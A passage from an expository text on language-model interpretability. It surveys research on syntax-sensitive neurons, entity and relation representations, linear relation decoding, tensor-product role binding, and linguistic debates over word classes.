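Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, measured predictions in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for neurons with an unusual distribution of values, which tend to respond very differently to similar inputs. They replaced only the negative values with zero in the top 1 percent of these neurons in each layer. As a control, they did the same to enough ordinary neurons to worsen next-word prediction by the same amount overall, which required 20 to 50 percent of the neurons in each layer.

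The small group had a much larger effect on grammar. It made all three models worse at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, while the control left this ability largely intact. But in Llama, the control did more harm on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, raising the average error rate by about 11 points, compared with 4 for the small group.

Kong and colleagues then sorted Llama's prediction errors by part of speech. There were more errors than in the control on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, but no such increase on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. This division between closed and open classes is much the same as in BERT, although Kong and colleagues chose the neurons without using tags.

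## How models represent entities and the relations between them

"Paris" and "mango" are both nouns, but only "Paris" names an entity, meaning one particular person, place or thing. "Paris", "London" and "Beethoven" all get the same proper-noun tag, so the tag doesn't distinguish one entity from another. Relations correspond even less closely to word classes. The phrase "is the capital of" relates a city to a country, but it consists of an auxiliary, a determiner, a noun and a preposition, none of which expresses the relation alone.

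Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Here, the subject is the entity that the fact is about, whatever its grammatical role in the sentence. A model could hardly have a separate component for each entity, because there are millions of entities, compared with only 17 part-of-speech tags. Instead, models seem to gather information about an entity into one vector, and later layers extract particular facts from it.

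### From several tokens to one vector

Many names take up several tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. A model that reads from left to right can't add information about Seattle to the hidden state for "Space", because many other phrases start with that word. The information collects at the last token of the name, "le".

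In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to trace how Gemma 2 recalls facts about an entity. They copied hidden states and attention outputs from a prompt about an entity whose facts the model could recall into a prompt about one whose facts it could not, and measured how much this restored the first prompt's prediction. In the early layers, some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) merge the entity's name into its last token. Later heads move facts from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

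However, the last token's vector doesn't contain the whole name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to make models write out a three-token sequence from the hidden state of its final token. The best model succeeded 19 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for three-token names in an earlier experiment that supplied context. A vector might still carry facts about Mandelbrot without the spelling "Mand-el-bro-t".

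A more serious problem is that the vector may represent the wrong entity. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) read off the words that OLMo-3-7B associated with various names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also a type of machine control. The last few tokens of a name seem to influence the vector most, and a first name may not be enough to correct it.

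One token position can also carry information about two entities. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports separate "slots" for the current entity and the previous one, but the tested models made only limited use of the slot for the previous entity, because they could usually attend to the earlier token instead.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for sparse autoencoder latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They asked Gemma 2 to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified entities as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the remaining entities.

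At the last token of each name, they scored every latent by how often it was active on unknown entities minus how often it was active on known ones. A latent active on 70 percent of unknown players and 10 percent of known players would score 0.6 for players. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a latent that worked only for songs could not rank first. They found the best latent for known entities the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

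The best latent for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best latent for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best latents were in the middle layers.

To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. They added a latent's direction, scaled to about twice the length of the hidden states, to the hidden states from the end of the name onwards. With the unknown-entity latent, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. With the known-entity latent, it declined slightly less often and invented facts about a player who does not exist. The unknown-entity latent also reduced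 the fact-extracting heads' attention to the name, which suggests how it might interfere with recall.

The directions can control the model, but the added vectors were too large to show whether it normally uses them. Che and Li (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*, 2026) reproduced the steering effect, raising the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent. They then changed the latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its ordinary range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it to the much higher value that steering produces raised the share by 12 points.

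They also paired questions about unknown entities with questions about known ones and copied a latent's value from one to the other. "Installing" copies the value from the unknown entity to the known one, and "removing" does the reverse. The table shows how much of the normal difference in behaviour each change reproduced or eliminated. The directions in the third and fourth rows are the average hidden state for unknown entities minus the average for known ones, computed without an autoencoder. The last row shows the same test for subject–verb agreement.

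| What was exchanged | Model | Installed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| 147 latents for grammatical number | Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% |

Installing the unknown-entity latent in Gemma changed behaviour by only about 3 points, compared with a normal difference of 27.7 points. None of the four results for single latents was clearly different from zero. In Llama, installing the direction had almost the full effect but removing it did almost nothing, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

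Grammatical number passes this test far better than familiarity with an entity. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agreement experiment changed 147 latents across six places in the network, while the entity experiments changed one latent or direction at a time. But the comparison still shows that the test can detect a feature the model uses.

A model's familiarity with an entity may also be a matter of degree. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. Probes separated the real names from the invented ones in every model family. In the models trained specifically for Polish, the probe's score also rose with the entity's Wikipedia page views (average rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in the other models). Steering Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity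 direction raised its refusal rate for well-known entities from 24 to 100 percent and lowered it for unknown ones from 73 percent to zero.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that, in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the directions that detect a behaviour were about 80 degrees from the directions that steer it (cosine 0.12 to 0.20).

### From France to Paris by a weighted sum

Recognising an entity is only the first step in recalling a fact about it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from France to Paris. The model starts with a hidden state *s* for the last token of "France" and ends with a hidden state *o*, from which it predicts "Paris". Many nonlinear steps lie between them. Hernandez and colleagues proposed that, for a fixed relation, one set of weighted sums can approximate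 them all:

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

The table of weights *W* and the constant vector *b* depend on the relation but not on the country. Researchers can get both from the model by measuring how *o* changes when they make small changes to *s*.

Suppose vectors have two numbers, and the model turns the vector for France, *s* = (1, 2), into (5, 0), the vector for Paris. Adding 0.1 to the first number of *s* changes the output to (5, 0.1), and adding 0.1 to the second changes it to (5.2, 0). Dividing each change in the output by 0.1 gives the columns of *W*, (0, 1) and (2, 0). Multiplying *W* by *s* gives (2 × 2, 1 × 1) = (4, 1), so *b* has to be (1, −1) to make the total (5, 0).

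Japan is represented by (3, −1). Multiplying by *W* gives (2 × (−1), 1 × 3) = (−2, 3), and adding *b* gives (−1, 2). If the model's output for Japan is close to (−1, 2), the approximation predicts "Tokyo", as the model does.

In a real model, the slopes differ between countries, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged *W* and *b* over eight examples. The average *W* was too small, so they multiplied it by 2.25 for their main model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. They chose the layer for *s* separately for each relation.

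The approximation was tested on 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. In 48 percent of the relations, the approximation agreed with GPT-J on more than 60 percent of new subjects.

| Relation | Possible answers | Agrees with the model | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
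| Adjective to its opposite | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| Person to occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, so the low score in the last row isn't due to missing knowledge. No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried did better. They suggest that a model can't encode such a large range of names linearly at a single layer.

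Simpler approximations did worse across all types of relation. One of them added the same vector to every subject's vector, and its worse results show that a relation isn't just a fixed difference between two vectors. Applying the weighted sums to the starting vectors also worked poorly, which is further evidence that the early layers add facts to the subject's vector.

The last column of the table comes from solving the equation for the input that gives a chosen output. To get Tokyo from France in the toy example, the output has to change by (−1, 2) − (5, 0) = (−6, 2). Multiplying (2, −3) by *W* gives this change, and adding (2, −3) to the vector for France gives (3, −1), the vector for Japan. With edits like this, Hernandez and colleagues got GPT-J to continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The edits confirm that the model's answer depends on the part of the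 subject's vector that *W* identifies.

The equation can also recover facts that remain in a model's hidden state but don't determine its output. Hernandez and colleagues tried to mislead GPT-J by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asking for the capital. On nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model gave the correct answer only 2 percent of the time. Applying *W* and *b* to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer 54 percent of the time.

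### Whether each relation has its own map

"Paris" is explicit in France's vector in the second of the five senses, since weighted sums can extract it. It is less clear that the relation "capital of" is explicit anywhere. *W* is a researcher's summary of what many layers do in response to a certain prompt, and the model may carry out this operation without representing it, as in Cummins's example of the chess program. But the same *W* also works for countries that weren't used to estimate it, which fits Davies's requirement of a common mechanism. The first and fifth senses are based on that requirement.

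In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether each relation has its own mechanism by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a character trait each worked on the other two relations, with about 65 percent accuracy. Maps that involve countries formed a similar group. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than encoding distinct relations.

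The maps are also highly redundant. Storing all 47 separately takes about 788 million numbers, but Christ and colleagues trained a shared structure with under a million numbers that predicted the correct answers more accurately. It could produce maps for new relations only if they were close to ones it had been trained on, except in arithmetic. After training on relations such as "plus 6", it was 96 percent accurate on arithmetic relations it had not been trained on.

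They also found that the map for a word's first letter works well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Both studies check only the first token of an answer, so some of the high scores for grammar may reflect little more than copying.

If *W* isn't specific to a relation, *b* may be. Rohweder and colleagues calculated *W* and *b* for two relations, a country's capital and its largest city, using 22 countries where the two cities differ. The *b* for capitals produced the right capital for 12 countries with its own *W* and 12 with the *W* for largest cities. Without a *W*, it produced no capitals. The *b* for largest cities was right for 12 countries with its own *W* and 8 with the *W* for capitals. Two relations about athletes gave similar results.

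The relation may therefore exist as a vector, at least in these four cases. If so, the words "the capital of" would determine *b*, *Ws* would supply what the model associates with the country, and the sum *Ws* + *b* would select the answer.

Rohweder and colleagues found further support for this view by predicting, without using the relation, where the linear approximation works. They placed each subject in the neutral prompt "… is known for" and measured how highly the resulting readout ranked the answer the model would give for a relation. Across 28 relations, the typical rank correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of the linear approximation. The approximation was 87.5 percent accurate for capitals, which are prominent among the things a model associates with a country, but 7.5 percent accurate for fathers, who are seldom prominent. The correlation was positive in all seven models they tested,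 but as low as 0.42 in GPT-J.

Some relations don't fit this explanation. People aren't known for their gender, yet the approximation predicts it well, probably because there are only two possible answers. The first-token problem also affects the results for universities. The model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and the approximation can match that answer without information about which university the person attended.

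A relation's linearity may also depend on how researchers test for it. Hernandez and colleagues found that accuracy for capitals stayed between 84 and 87 percent across four wordings of the prompt. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a probe instead of measuring slopes. They found that linearity varied between models and layers, and that rewording affected it to different degrees.

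### Opposites, synonyms and kinds

Words that appear in the same contexts can have opposite meanings. "Happy" and "sad" are both adjectives that describe people, days and feelings. A model that represented only where words occur would have trouble distinguishing opposites from synonyms.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied four relations between words in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B: synonyms, antonyms (opposites), hypernyms (more general terms) and hyponyms (more specific terms). They took 1,000 pairs for each relation from WordNet, a large database of English words, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They placed each pair in neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the hidden states of all tokens, and trained linear probes to identify the relation. Random guessing among the five types would be right 20 percent of the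 time.

They then trained probes on sparse autoencoder latents and picked the few hundred latents with the largest weights for each relation. They added these latents to unrelated pairs to see how many more pairs the probe would assign to the relation. They also removed the latents from related pairs to see how often the probe would stop giving the correct answer.

| Relation | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama, best layer | Llama, latents added | Llama, latents removed |
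|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym (happy, sad) | 68% | 73% | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| Hyponym (dog, beagle) | 58% | 64% | 84% | 75% | 41% |
| Hypernym (dog, animal) | 54% | 56% | 75% | 69% | 35% |
| Synonym (happy, joyful) | 49% | 54% | 74% | 66% | 24% |

Antonyms were the easiest to identify in every model, although their hidden states were about as close together as those of synonyms. A linear probe can therefore find a distinction that can't be seen from overall closeness.

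Part of speech may have helped the probe. WordNet arranges nouns and verbs into hierarchies but not adjectives, so two adjectives can't form a hypernym or hyponym pair. Diera and Scherp kept the proportions of nouns, verbs and adjectives realistic in the dataset as a whole, but that doesn't remove this clue.

Hypernymy and hyponymy are the same relation seen from opposite ends, so a model that represents its direction should handle both equally well. Diera and Scherp swapped the two words in each test pair and reversed the correct label. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on hypernym pairs and by 24 to 29 points on hyponym pairs, depending on the model. Llama's accuracy on hyponym pairs fell from 89 to 65 percent. A probe that ignored word order would have given the swapped pairs their old labels and got nearly all of them wrong, so Llama's hidden states carry some information about direction.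 The difference between the two drops is harder to interpret, because the article gives "dog, animal" as a hypernym pair in one place and "animal, dog" in another.

Diera and Scherp suggest that many latents carry the hypernym signal redundantly, while a small set carries the hyponym signal. Removing latents reduced the probe's preference for the correct relation by 0.94 standardised units for hyponyms and 0.18 for hypernyms. But the share of pairs the probe then got wrong differed by only 6 percentage points between the two relations.

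The interventions also provide little evidence about Llama itself. Diera and Scherp changed the latents that the probe weighted most heavily, which was bound to affect the probe's answer. They did not test whether the changes affected the words Llama predicts, and they limit their causal claims to the probe.

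## How models represent who did what to whom

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, and "dog" and "cat" are nouns in both. A model that only added up the words' vectors would get the same total for both sentences. To tell them apart, a model has to combine each noun with its role in the event.

Linguists call the participant that acts the "agent" and the one it acts on the "patient". These thematic roles don't always match subject and object. In "the cat was chased by the dog", the subject is "cat", but the agent is the dog. A probe can often detect from a noun's hidden state whether it is a subject or an object, but a model needs more than that distinction to understand the passive. It also can't learn roles one fact at a time, as it might learn that Paris is the capital of France, because people constantly combine nouns in ways that no earlier text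 contains.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argued that neural networks had no adequate way to represent such combinations. It contrasted networks with "Classical" systems, in which a complex symbol literally contains simpler ones. The symbol for "John loves the girl" has parts that stand for John, the girl and loving, and the system's operations depend on how these parts fit together.

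Their main evidence was that language is systematic. Anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, because each phrase is a separate entry. A Classical system builds both sentences from the same parts, so if it can build one, it can build the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered networks that represent a sentence as a set of features, with one feature for each combination of a noun and a role, such as "John-subject" or "Mary-object". They found two problems with this. "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object" would be separate features with nothing in common, even though both are about Mary. The set also wouldn't record which features belong together. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would have the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates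 Mary": John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, a loving and a hating. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

They accepted that a network could imitate a Classical system, but argued that the network would then only be the hardware that runs the symbols. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes this as a dilemma. A network theory is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, and it isn't an alternative to structured symbols if it explains systematicity by implementing them.

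### Multiplying words by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, set out a method that began as a response to this attack. It treats a sentence as a set of roles, each with a filler, and gives every role and every filler its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. Adding the results for all the roles gives the vector for the sentence:

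*S* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂

This multiplication is called the tensor product and is written ⊗. Suppose "dog" is (2, 1), "cat" is (1, 3), the role of chaser is (1, 1) and the role of the one chased is (1, −1). Binding "dog" to the role of chaser gives (2 × 1, 2 × 1, 1 × 1, 1 × 1), or (2, 2, 1, 1).

| | The dog chased the cat | The cat chased the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser's noun ⊗ (1, 1) | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3, 3) |
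| Other noun ⊗ (1, −1) | (1, −1, 3, −3) | (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Sum | (3, 1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The two sums are different, although they come from the same four vectors. An "unbinding" vector, here (0.5, 0.5), recovers the noun that did the chasing. Its weighted sum is 1 with the chaser role and 0 with the other role, so it keeps the chaser and removes the other noun. For the first sentence, it turns the pair (3, 1) into 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 and the pair (4, −2) into 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, giving (2, 1), which is "dog". For the second sentence, the same steps give (1, 3), which is "cat". The vector (0.5, −0.5) recovers the noun that was chased.

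Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. This requires each role vector to have at least as many numbers as there are roles, so adding the verb as a third filler would need role vectors with at least three numbers. A network of fixed size can hold more bindings than this, but its answers gradually become less accurate as more are added.

The method solves the first of Fodor and Pylyshyn's problems, because "dog" contributes the same vector whether the dog chases or flees. The second problem returns if both halves of "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" use the same agent and patient roles, since the sums for the two readings would be identical. Smolensky handles this kind of nesting by applying the method again, binding the whole vector for each clause to a further role, such as "first clause". Each further level multiplies the size of the vector. In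 the toy example, binding a clause of four numbers to a role of two numbers produces eight numbers.

### Role-and-filler structure in current models

Language models aren't designed to use tensor products, but training might lead to something similar. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for this structure in three language models and three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector for uses such as search. Every sentence had the form "the linguist will help the chef", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects and 5 verbs, for 29,645 combinations. For the language models, they used the last layer's hidden state at the full stop, since that token comes after all the words in the sentence.

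They then trained a small separate network, a tensor product encoder, to predict these vectors from the words alone. It learns a vector for each word and each role, binds and adds them as Smolensky proposed, and passes the total through one set of weighted sums:

*h* ≈ *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + *f*₃ ⊗ *r*₃) + *b*

The first results column below shows how well this worked on sentences outside the encoder's training data. *R*² is the share of the variation between sentences that the prediction explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector.

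| Model | *R*² from the words alone | Latent quality, ordinary autoencoder | Latent quality, supervised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.94 | 73% | 100% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.92 | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.90 | 81% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 94% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.64 | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 98% | 99% |

The fit is close for the embedding models and looser for the language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest the fit is looser because the language models weren't trained to summarise a sentence in their representation of its full stop. The unexplained 26 to 36 percent may also include effects of particular combinations of words, which a sum of separate contributions can't capture.

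A good fit is weaker evidence for Smolensky's structure than it seems. The encoder represents each word with at least 128 numbers, and there are only 82 words, so the weighted sums in *W* can turn "actor as subject" and "actor as object" into two unrelated vectors. These vectors would fit equally well, but they would be the features that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to.

Another experiment does distinguish the two possibilities. Zhang and McCoy used training sentences in which seven nouns were never the subject and seven others were never the object. An encoder with an unrelated vector for each combination of noun and role would have learned nothing about the missing combinations. The average *R*² was 0.95 on sentences that contained them and 0.97 on sentences with familiar combinations. Part of the 0.95 comes from the other words in each sentence, which were in familiar roles, but a badly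 predicted noun should have lowered the score by much more than 0.02. The phrase book lacks this kind of systematicity. Zhang and McCoy ran this test on the three embedding models but not on the language models.

### Latents for a word in a role

The other columns of the table concern sparse autoencoders. Zhang and McCoy defined 159 concepts, one for each of the 77 nouns as subject, one for each as object, and one for each verb. For example, "subject-actor" means that the noun "actor" is the subject. They trained both ordinary and supervised autoencoders. The supervised ones have one latent for each concept and learn from labels when that latent should be active. Quality is the chance that a latent is more active on a sentence that contains its concept than on one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50 percent.

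Both kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the vectors well, with an *R*² of at least 0.96 in every model. Their *R*² is higher than the encoder's because an autoencoder starts from the vector itself instead of the words. The ordinary autoencoders scored lower on quality, by 2 to 6 points in the language models and by 5 to 27 in the embedding models. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce ModernBERT's vectors almost perfectly with latents that often don't match a word in a role.

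The smaller gap in the language models may not be strong evidence about those models, because Zhang and McCoy selected the ordinary autoencoders differently. For the language models, they chose the ones with the best quality scores out of many training runs. For the embedding models, they looked for the best balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. The ordinary autoencoders' scores are also generous, because each latent counts towards whichever concept it fits best, so several latents could match "subject-actor" while none matched "subject-chef".

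Zhang and McCoy also calculated latents directly from the tensor product encoder, with no further training. The quality of these latents was between 95 and 100 percent. In the toy example, the weights (0.3, 0.3, −0.1, −0.1) combine unbinding the chaser with checking whether it is "dog". They give 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1 for (3, 1, 4, −2) and 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0 for (3, −1, 4, 2). A latent for "dog as chaser" can thus look like an indivisible feature even though its weights come from a word vector and a role vector that other latents share.

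To test whether models use this structure, Zhang and McCoy gave the three language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "linguist". They copied hidden states between prompts that differed only in the first noun, and measured how far the answer changed. They then repeated this with hidden states they calculated by exchanging one bound noun for another in the encoder. The effects of the real and calculated states correlated above 0.999 across layers and positions.

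The calculated change is evidently enough to change the models' answers. But the right answer is always the one noun that the second sentence doesn't repeat, so a model could find it without working out who saw whom. Swapping the roles of the same two nouns would be a better test of binding.

### The same roles in different grammar

Every sentence in the encoder experiments was active, so the subject was always the agent and always came first. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated these properties, starting with 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". The passive "the author was saved by the lawyer" has the same roles but different grammar. Swapping the nouns, as in "the author saved the lawyer", reverses the roles without changing the grammar. If a model's representations depended more on roles than on grammar,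 the original should be closer to the passive than to the swapped sentence.

They measured closeness by the cosine between sentence vectors in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Persimmon (8 billion). In all four models, the original was closer to the sentence with reversed roles. When 120 people rated the similarity of such pairs from 1 to 100, they rated the original as more similar to the other sentence. The raters found a sentence with reversed roles no more similar to the original than a passive that reversed the roles and also replaced the nouns and verb with synonyms.

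So roles influence overall similarity in these models much less than they influence people's judgments, but the models may still represent them. Suppose the toy vectors had a fifth number, 4 for active sentences and −4 for passive ones. "The dog chased the cat" would have a cosine of 0.78 with "the cat chased the dog" and only 0.30 with its passive, yet one could still recover the chaser perfectly from the first four numbers. The human ratings are also a different kind of measurement, as Denning and colleagues acknowledge, because people were asked to judge similarity and the models were not.

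Their second experiment therefore looked for role information in any part of the vector. It used 12 sentence structures, from "the man gave the woman the milk" to "it was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", each with the man as giver in one version and the woman in the other. With only actives and passives, a classifier could succeed through a shortcut, such as detecting whether the nouns had changed places and whether one sentence contained "by", but no single shortcut like this works for all 12 structures.

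Linear classifiers used the difference between two sentence vectors to predict whether the roles matched. They were trained on ten structures and tested on the other two, in every possible combination. Most scored below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Classifiers using the best layer, which was in GPT-2, averaged about 63 percent, but their results for different pairs of structures ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent, so they had hardly learned a general rule.

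Role information was much clearer in BERT's attention heads. For each head, Denning and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the attention weights between the verb and the nouns, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the others. The classifier for the best head was 79 percent accurate, and those for many other heads did better than chance. In the best head, the weight from the verb to the agent was higher than the weight from the verb to the patient in most structures, regardless of the nouns' positions. For comparison, about 70 percent of people gave the higher similarity rating to the pair with matching roles, although that figure isn't strictly an accuracy.

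These results conflict less than they seem to. A head calculates each weight by multiplying numbers from one word's hidden state by numbers from another's, so the individual words' hidden states must contain enough information to work out the roles. The hidden-state classifiers used only one token per sentence, either the full stop or BERT's special summary token. That token's hidden state may not encode the roles, or may encode them in a nonlinear form that a linear classifier can't use. Denning and colleagues studied heads only in BERT, because their method needs attention in both directions, and they did not test whether the heads affect the words BERT predicts.

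The difference from Zhang and McCoy's results is probably due more to the sentences than to the models. Linear probes on the same full stop in Qwen3-8B identified the subject and the object more than 99 percent of the time. With a single active template, however, the subject is always the first noun, so this result can't separate the two. Fitting tensor product encoders to a mix of active and passive sentences, once with agent and patient as the roles and once with first and second noun, would show which description fits better.

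### Is a recoverable word really there?

A defender of Classical symbols can accept the arithmetic and still deny that (3, 1, 4, −2) contains "dog", because Fodor and Pylyshyn require a symbol's parts to be literally present in it. A machine that writes "John loves the girl" on a tape has also written "John", and what it does next depends on that part. In the tensor product, each of the four numbers mixes both nouns and both roles, so (2, 1) has to be calculated, and being able to calculate it doesn't prove that it was there beforehand.

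Smolensky's reply is that a network doesn't have to extract "dog" for the dog to affect what it computes. A layer can apply the weights (0.3, 0.3, −0.1, −0.1) directly to the mixed vector and respond to a dog in the role of chaser in a single step. He also rejects the other half of McLaughlin's dilemma, that the network merely implements symbols. In his view, symbols usefully describe the information, but the processing satisfies many soft constraints at once and doesn't follow symbolic rules one after another. Philosophers hadn't settled the matter by 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* listed Smolensky's method among several attempts to meet the challenge and found it generally unclear whether any of them had.

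Some of this disagreement is about the word "explicit". Roles that can be recovered by unbinding are explicit on Kirsh's account, because unbinding is a weighted sum that takes the same number of steps for any noun. They are also separable from particular words, since one unbinding vector works for every noun. They have no unit of their own unless directions count as units, a question Steiner's definition also left open for word classes.

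Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that the structure cause the behaviour. This requirement doesn't depend on definitions, and Smolensky's reply answers it less completely. He proved that a network can bind words to roles, but a network can equally well have a separate feature for every combination. Since networks don't have to use binding, his proof can't by itself explain why speakers are always systematic, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. The explanation also needs evidence that training favours binding.

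They also doubted that learning from statistics could take account of structure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, tested a simple case with an artificial language. Its sequences included one word of class B and two of class A, in the order BAA or ABA. Words of class M appeared only with BAA, and words of class N only with ABA. Since both orders contain the same classes in the same numbers, counting which words occur together can't separate M from N. Small transformers still learned the difference, and predicted the right order in combinations they had never seen. When M and N both appeared with ABA, a network trained for 15 times as long never separated them.

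Training on prediction can therefore make a network sensitive to the order of symbols as well as to which symbols appear. But the network may not treat BAA as a structure with roles, because it can tell the two orders apart just by detecting whether an A comes immediately before the B. The language also had no meanings, so nothing in it corresponded to an agent or a patient.

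## Learned groupings compared with linguists' categories

Most of the experiments so far looked inside a model for categories that linguists had already named, such as noun or subject. But linguists disagree about whether every language has nouns, verbs and adjectives, and a network might predict text better by grouping words in some other way.

*Escaping ethnocentrism in the study of word-class universals* (Haspelmath, 2012) contrasts two ways to approach an unfamiliar language. A linguist can look for whatever categories describe it most elegantly, or can start with categories suggested by other languages and check whether they fit. Researchers who study language models have the same choice. They can train a probe on part-of-speech tags, which means starting with a ready-made set of categories, or they can train a sparse autoencoder, which uses no labels and so can find groupings that nobody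 was looking for.

### Whether every language has the same word classes

Baker (2003), in *Lexical categories and the nature of the grammar*, argues that all natural languages have essentially the same three-way distinction between nouns, verbs and adjectives. Part of the argument is that speakers of a language without adjectives could express nearly as much by using longer phrases, yet no such language seems to exist. If none does, the usefulness of adjectives can't be the whole reason languages have them, so Baker looks for an explanation in the design of the human capacity for language.

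Examples from Cantonese are among those that make other linguists doubtful. Cantonese speakers need a word for "be" to say "he's not a student", but not to say "he's not young" or "he's not crying", so by this test "young" behaves like a verb. In Lillooet, a Salishan language of western Canada, the words for "woman", "smart" and "arrive" can all begin a sentence about a chief in the same way, without a word for "be". In Tagalog, the marker *ang* can come before the words for "boatman", "kind" or "returned" to refer to the boatman, the kind one or the one who returned.

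In *Word-class universals and language-particular analysis*, Haspelmath gives examples from Tagalog and Mohawk but denies that they show whether a language distinguishes nouns from verbs, because the answer depends on which constructions count. Tagalog treats words for things, actions and properties alike after *ang*, but it uses one marker for "father" in "father's house" and a different one for "small" in "small house". In Mohawk, words for properties resemble verbs in some ways and differ from them in others. A linguist could call them adjectives or a special kind of verb, and Baker accepts that the question of which they are has no answer.

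The number of classes also has no natural limit. In German, *sehr* ("very") modifies many adjectives and some verbs, so one could define a class of the words it modifies. Haspelmath thinks a complete description of any language would probably need hundreds of classes. Some linguists have proposed that English words like "walk" and "hammer" belong to a third class, separate from nouns and verbs, which one might call "nomiverbs". All 78 words in Houghton and colleagues' study would belong to it.

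Croft (2023) similarly argues that a word class consists of the words that occur in a particular construction in a particular language, so two languages can't share a class. Croft compares a class to a population whose members are actual uses of words, linked by speakers copying earlier uses.

Croft and Haspelmath do think something about word classes is universal, but they find it in the extra words and endings that languages use to mark unusual combinations. English has several, shown here in italics.

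| Type of word | Referring to something | Modifying a noun | Making a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | the house | the rent *of* the house | she *is* a student |
| Property | the new *one* | the new house | the dog *is* big |
| Action | the open*ing* | the work *that* they did | they work |

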